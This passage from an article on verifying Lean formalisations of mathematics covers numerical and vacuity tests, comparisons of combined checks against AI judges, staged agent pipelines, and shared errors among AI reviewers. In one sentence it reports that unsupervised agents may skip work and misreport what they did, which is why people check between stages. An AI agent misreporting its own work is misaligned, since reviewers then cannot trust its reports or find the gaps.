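A numerical test calculates both sides of an equation at sample points. At s = 1/4, both sides of the reflection formula are about 4.443. If the Lean statement had sin(s) in place of sin(πs), the right side would be about 12.70, and the test would fail.

Mei and Douglas's program turns the Lean statement into Python calculations. Each Lean function has one fixed Python counterpart, so a wrong pairing should show up in many tests.

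These tests can also expose errors in the source. One textbook statement concerns a function f that is differentiable on and around the unit disk in the complex plane, with f(0) ≠ 0. It claims that there is a constant C such that

|1 − Σ f⁽ᵏ⁾(0)zᵏ / (k! f(0))| ≤ C|z|^(m+1)

for every natural number m and every z with |z| ≤ 1, where the sum runs from k = 0 to m. Let f(z) = e^z and m = 1. The sum is then 1 + z, so the inequality says that |z| ≤ C|z|². At z = 0.01 this requires C to be at least 100, and at z = 0.001 at least 1,000, so no constant works. The Lean version translated the false claim faithfully, and every AI judge in the comparison accepted it. Only the numerical test objected.

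Many statements don't allow such a test, including definitions, limits and infinite sums. The test also often misses a wrong domain. If an identity holds for all complex numbers but the Lean version covers only positive real ones, the two sides agree at every point the program tries. A domain that is too wide can be just as hard to detect. In Lean, x · (1/x) = 1 fails only at x = 0, where 1/x is 0 by convention, and a random sample will almost never include that point.

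### Tests for vacuous statements

Some vacuous statements are easy to find by searching the code. *Lean-GAP* (2026) lists eleven suspicious patterns, such as a theorem whose conclusion is just `True`, or one asserting that some x exists without requiring anything of it. A theorem can look sensible while a definition it relies on sets the central concept to `True`. Mei and Douglas also check whether a simple tactic proves the whole statement.

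Contradictory hypotheses are harder to find. Mei and Douglas take the finished proof, replace the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless symbol called `VacQ`, and run the proof again. A simple example shows why this works:

```
theorem strange (n : ℕ) (h : n < 0) : n^2 = 7 :=  -- no natural number is below 0
  absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero n)                    -- so anything follows

theorem test (n : ℕ) (h : n < 0) : VacQ :=        -- same hypothesis, no real conclusion
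  absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero n)                    -- and the same proof still works
```

If a proof works for any conclusion, the theorem's hypotheses most likely contradict each other.

The case behind this test concerns the Fresnel integral C(z) = ∫₀ᶻ cos(πt²/2) dt. It has infinitely many zeros in the part of the complex plane where the real and imaginary parts are both positive. The source lists these zeros in order of increasing absolute value and gives a formula for their approximate positions. The Lean version assumed a sequence containing all of them in order of increasing *real part*. No such sequence exists:

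1. According to the formula, the zeros get closer and closer to the real axis. The 100th is near 20 + 0.07i.
2. If x + iy is a zero, so is its mirror image y + ix. There is therefore another zero near 0.07 + 20i, and later zeros have mirror images whose real parts are closer still to 0.
3. The first zero in the sequence would need the smallest real part of all, but there is always a zero with a smaller one.

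Lean could therefore prove the formula, or anything else, from these hypotheses. The direct judge and the back-translation judge both accepted the statement as faithful, although "real part" and "absolute value" are visibly different.

Copying the source's order wouldn't have been enough to repair the statement, because a zero and its mirror image have the same absolute value, and a sequence with strictly increasing absolute values can't contain both. The statement also has to leave out the mirror images, for instance by requiring each zero's imaginary part to be smaller than its real part. The source doesn't state this explicitly.

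Mei and Douglas added the vacuity test after a review of the proof exposed this fault, so the case doesn't show that the test finds new faults. They also planted impossible hypotheses in 20 other statements. Back-translation caught all 20, but the vacuity test caught none, presumably because those statements had no finished proofs to rerun. The vacuity test can also miss a contradiction that the proof doesn't use. Proving that some object satisfies all the hypotheses would rule out a contradiction, but for the Fresnel zeros that would be a hard theorem in itself.

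### Results on labelled statements

Mei and Douglas's combined checks flag a statement if any one of them objects. The researchers compared this method with a single GPT-5.5 judge on the special-function statements described earlier and on two other sets labelled correct or wrong:

| Statements (correct / wrong) | Method | Wrong among those accepted | Correct ones flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special functions (182 / 289) | Combined checks | 4.8% | 45.1% |
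| | GPT-5.5 | 15.7% | 17.6% |
| ProofNet, undergraduate problems (163 / 204) | Combined checks | 9.2% | 14.7% |
| | GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 8.0% |
| *Beyond Compilation*, university textbooks (245 / 106) | Combined checks | 1.9% | 38.4% |
| | GPT-5.5 | 4.4% | 11.4% |

The combined checks let through fewer errors on every set, but the special-function set favours them. It includes 100 past errors from the project's own log, 76 of which the numerical or vacuity test had originally found. Excluding the log and five library entries that human reviewers had rejected leaves 184 wrong statements. The combined checks missed five of these and GPT-5.5 missed eight, a much smaller difference.

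ProofNet is a fairer test because its labels come from another team's audit. The combined checks missed 14 of its 204 wrong statements, while GPT-5.5 missed 26.

The *Beyond Compilation* labels are the least reliable because they come from GPT-5.2, an older model from the same family as the judge being tested. The numerical test flagged 41 statements that GPT-5.2 had marked correct, and experts found a real defect in every one, usually in the textbook's own wording. Many of the combined checks' apparent false alarms on this set were therefore not false.

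The combined checks missed five faults on the special-function set. Two involved points where a function is undefined and Lean supplies a default value. In another, part of the source was missing. The other two were real errors from earlier in the project.

### What false alarms cost the reviewer

The numerical test costs about 20 cents per statement and back-translation about 7 cents, much less than the reviewer's time. On the special-function set, the combined checks flagged 366 statements, compared with 293 for GPT-5.5. A person using the combined checks would have to read 73 more statements to find 23 more errors, which seems worthwhile.

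The tradeoff gets worse when errors are rare. Suppose 5% of the Lean versions of all 8,833 equations were wrong and the same rates held. The combined checks would flag about 4,200 statements and miss about 8 errors, while GPT-5.5 would flag about 1,900 and miss about 43. With the combined checks, the reviewer would read about 67 extra statements for each extra error found. About nine in ten of the combined checks' flags would be false alarms, and a reviewer who keeps finding nothing wrong may start approving flagged statements without much thought.

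*Beyond Compilation* describes a real case of this. GPT-5.2 rejected 54 translations by two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but a later review by AI models found translation errors in only four. Fewer of GPT-5.2's objections were right because the translators had improved, not because it had become stricter.

Mei and Douglas made their checks strict on purpose and argue that AI auditors can deal with many of the false alarms. Strict checks are worth having for a single important theorem, because a false alarm takes a few minutes to review and a person should read the statement anyway. In a large library, people may never read the statements that pass.

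### Fixing the statements before the proofs

Mei and Douglas divide the work into stages. No equation may simply disappear along the way:

1. **Extract.** Agents write each definition once and use it to state the equations in Lean, without proofs. Every equation must either appear in Lean or have a written reason for its absence.
2. **Verify.** Agents run the semantic and numerical checks. They correct simple mistakes, such as a wrong sign, and run the checks again. Every statement must either pass or go into a file for human review.
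3. **Prove.** Agents fill in the proofs without changing the statements. Every theorem must end up with a complete proof or an entry in a list of unproved results.

The vacuity test comes last because it needs a proof, and it can cancel an earlier approval.

Auditor agents review the files at each stage, fix simple problems, and leave the rest to people. A corrected statement must pass the checks again. Only a person can approve a statement that fails them, for example because the source has a misprint. The project has found misprints in three of the library's equations, which the library's committee has confirmed and corrected.

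Mei and Douglas give two reasons for not leaving agents unsupervised between stages. An agent may spend a lot of money on one problem and get stuck, or it may skip work without saying so and misreport what it has done. People also have to choose between possible definitions and recognise the source's unstated conditions.

The stages don't guarantee that every proved statement has passed the checks. By its own count, the project has stated 1,326 equations, verified 641 and proved 1,142. At least 501 statements therefore have a complete proof but no approval, so users of the library have to look for both.

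### Proving easy consequences

A reader can also test a definition by proving something that should obviously follow from it. *Formal Conjectures* includes a definition for polynomials whose coefficients are all odd. Its first version required the coefficient of *every* power of x to be odd. In Lean, a polynomial has coefficient 0 for every power above its degree, and 0 is even, so no polynomial satisfied the definition. Anyone who had tried to prove that x + 1 satisfies it would have noticed the mistake. A good set of tests also includes something that should fail, such as x + 2, because a definition that accepts every polynomial would pass the x + 1 test.

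The collection now has 2,144 small tests of this kind, and Browning and colleagues suggested similar ones to the AI models that audited their *Annals* statements.

Such tests matter most when there is too much to read. Commelin and Topaz (2023), in *Abstraction boundaries and spec driven development in pure mathematics*, discuss the liquid tensor experiment, a project they led to formalise a theorem by Dustin Clausen and Peter Scholze. The theorem is that certain algebraic objects called Ext groups are zero, and its formal statement depends on several thousand definitions. If somebody had defined every Ext group to be zero, the theorem would have been trivial. The project therefore includes a proof that one particular Ext group is *not* zero, a kind of reasoning that Commelin and Topaz call the "duck test".

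Some tests rule out more errors than others. The Lean community's *Definitions in the liquid tensor experiment* describes a proof that Lean's real numbers form a complete ordered field, and that every other such field is a copy of them. This determines the real numbers completely, so the reader needn't look at how Lean constructs them. The nonzero Ext group rules out only one gross error, and a subtler mistake could go undetected.

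### Reusing reviewed statements

A statement is easier to check when it needs less new code. *Formalizing Carleson's Theorem in Lean* (2026) describes a project that gathers its main theorems, and all the definitions they need beyond Mathlib, in one file of 170 lines, less than a hundredth of the whole. Comparator confirms that the proved theorem matches the file. About a quarter of the file's lines will soon move to Mathlib, where other people will review them. Gusakov and Watt write in *Structuring Definitions in Mathematical Libraries* (2025) that a definition's inclusion in such a library is usually a sign that it is good, partly because contributors have tested it on standard theorems.

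A person can also reuse a whole theorem statement. When OpenAI formalised its Navier–Stokes proof, it took the statement from *Formal Conjectures* and changed only technical details such as imports and notation. A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem about polynomials, was also confirmed using an existing statement. Both statements were written before the proofs, so nobody could have weakened them to make the proofs work.

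Earlier review can still miss errors, however. An audit of 100 statements from *Formal Conjectures* found 14 unfaithful ones, although only three weakened the intended claim. A faulty definition can do more damage in a shared library than in a single project because everything built on it inherits the fault.

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FormaTheoria*, try to catch such faults early. Their agents have formalised a large part of the theory behind the classification of finite simple groups. A separate review checks each new definition or theorem, and the system then protects those approved from later changes. In a small pilot, the agents translated only six of ten items correctly without this review.

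### When the writer and the checkers share a blind spot

Adding a second AI reviewer may help little. *Beyond Compilation* tested a two-stage review on 57 statements that most human reviewers had judged unfaithful. Claude Opus 5.5 examined each statement with access to Lean, and GPT-6.1 Sol then examined it with Claude's review in view. This two-stage review caught 47 of the 57, while GPT-6.1 Sol alone caught 46. Flagging every statement that either stage objected to raised the total to 54, but it also flagged seven of the 12 statements that most human reviewers had accepted.

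*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two models are more likely to share errors if they come from the same developer or if both are accurate. So better models may make fewer errors but share more of those that remain. To reduce shared errors, Meek and colleagues chose a judge from a different model family for their back-translations. But they used the same model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, as both translator and direct judge, so if it misunderstood a convention, both checks could be wrong.

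A shared misunderstanding could have escaped notice in Ilin's theorem about plasma. If a translator made the same mistake as Ilin and read Lean's condition for "analytic" as "smooth", the judge would find "smooth" in the source too, and every check would pass. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) makes the general point that an internally consistent shared error leaves no contradiction to detect.

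Numerical tests help because a calculation doesn't depend on how a model reads the statement. But Mei and Douglas's cost figures include two or three API calls per statement for the numerical check, so a model apparently still helps to set it up. A numerical test also wouldn't have helped with Ilin's theorem, whose domain is too narrow.

Reviewers should read a random sample of the statements that pass the checks as well as those that are flagged, because otherwise they will never see a fault that all the checks miss. In Mei and Douglas's labelled data, human review rejected three of 140 different library theorems that already had a semantic approval and a complete proof, which gives a rough idea of what reviewers might find.
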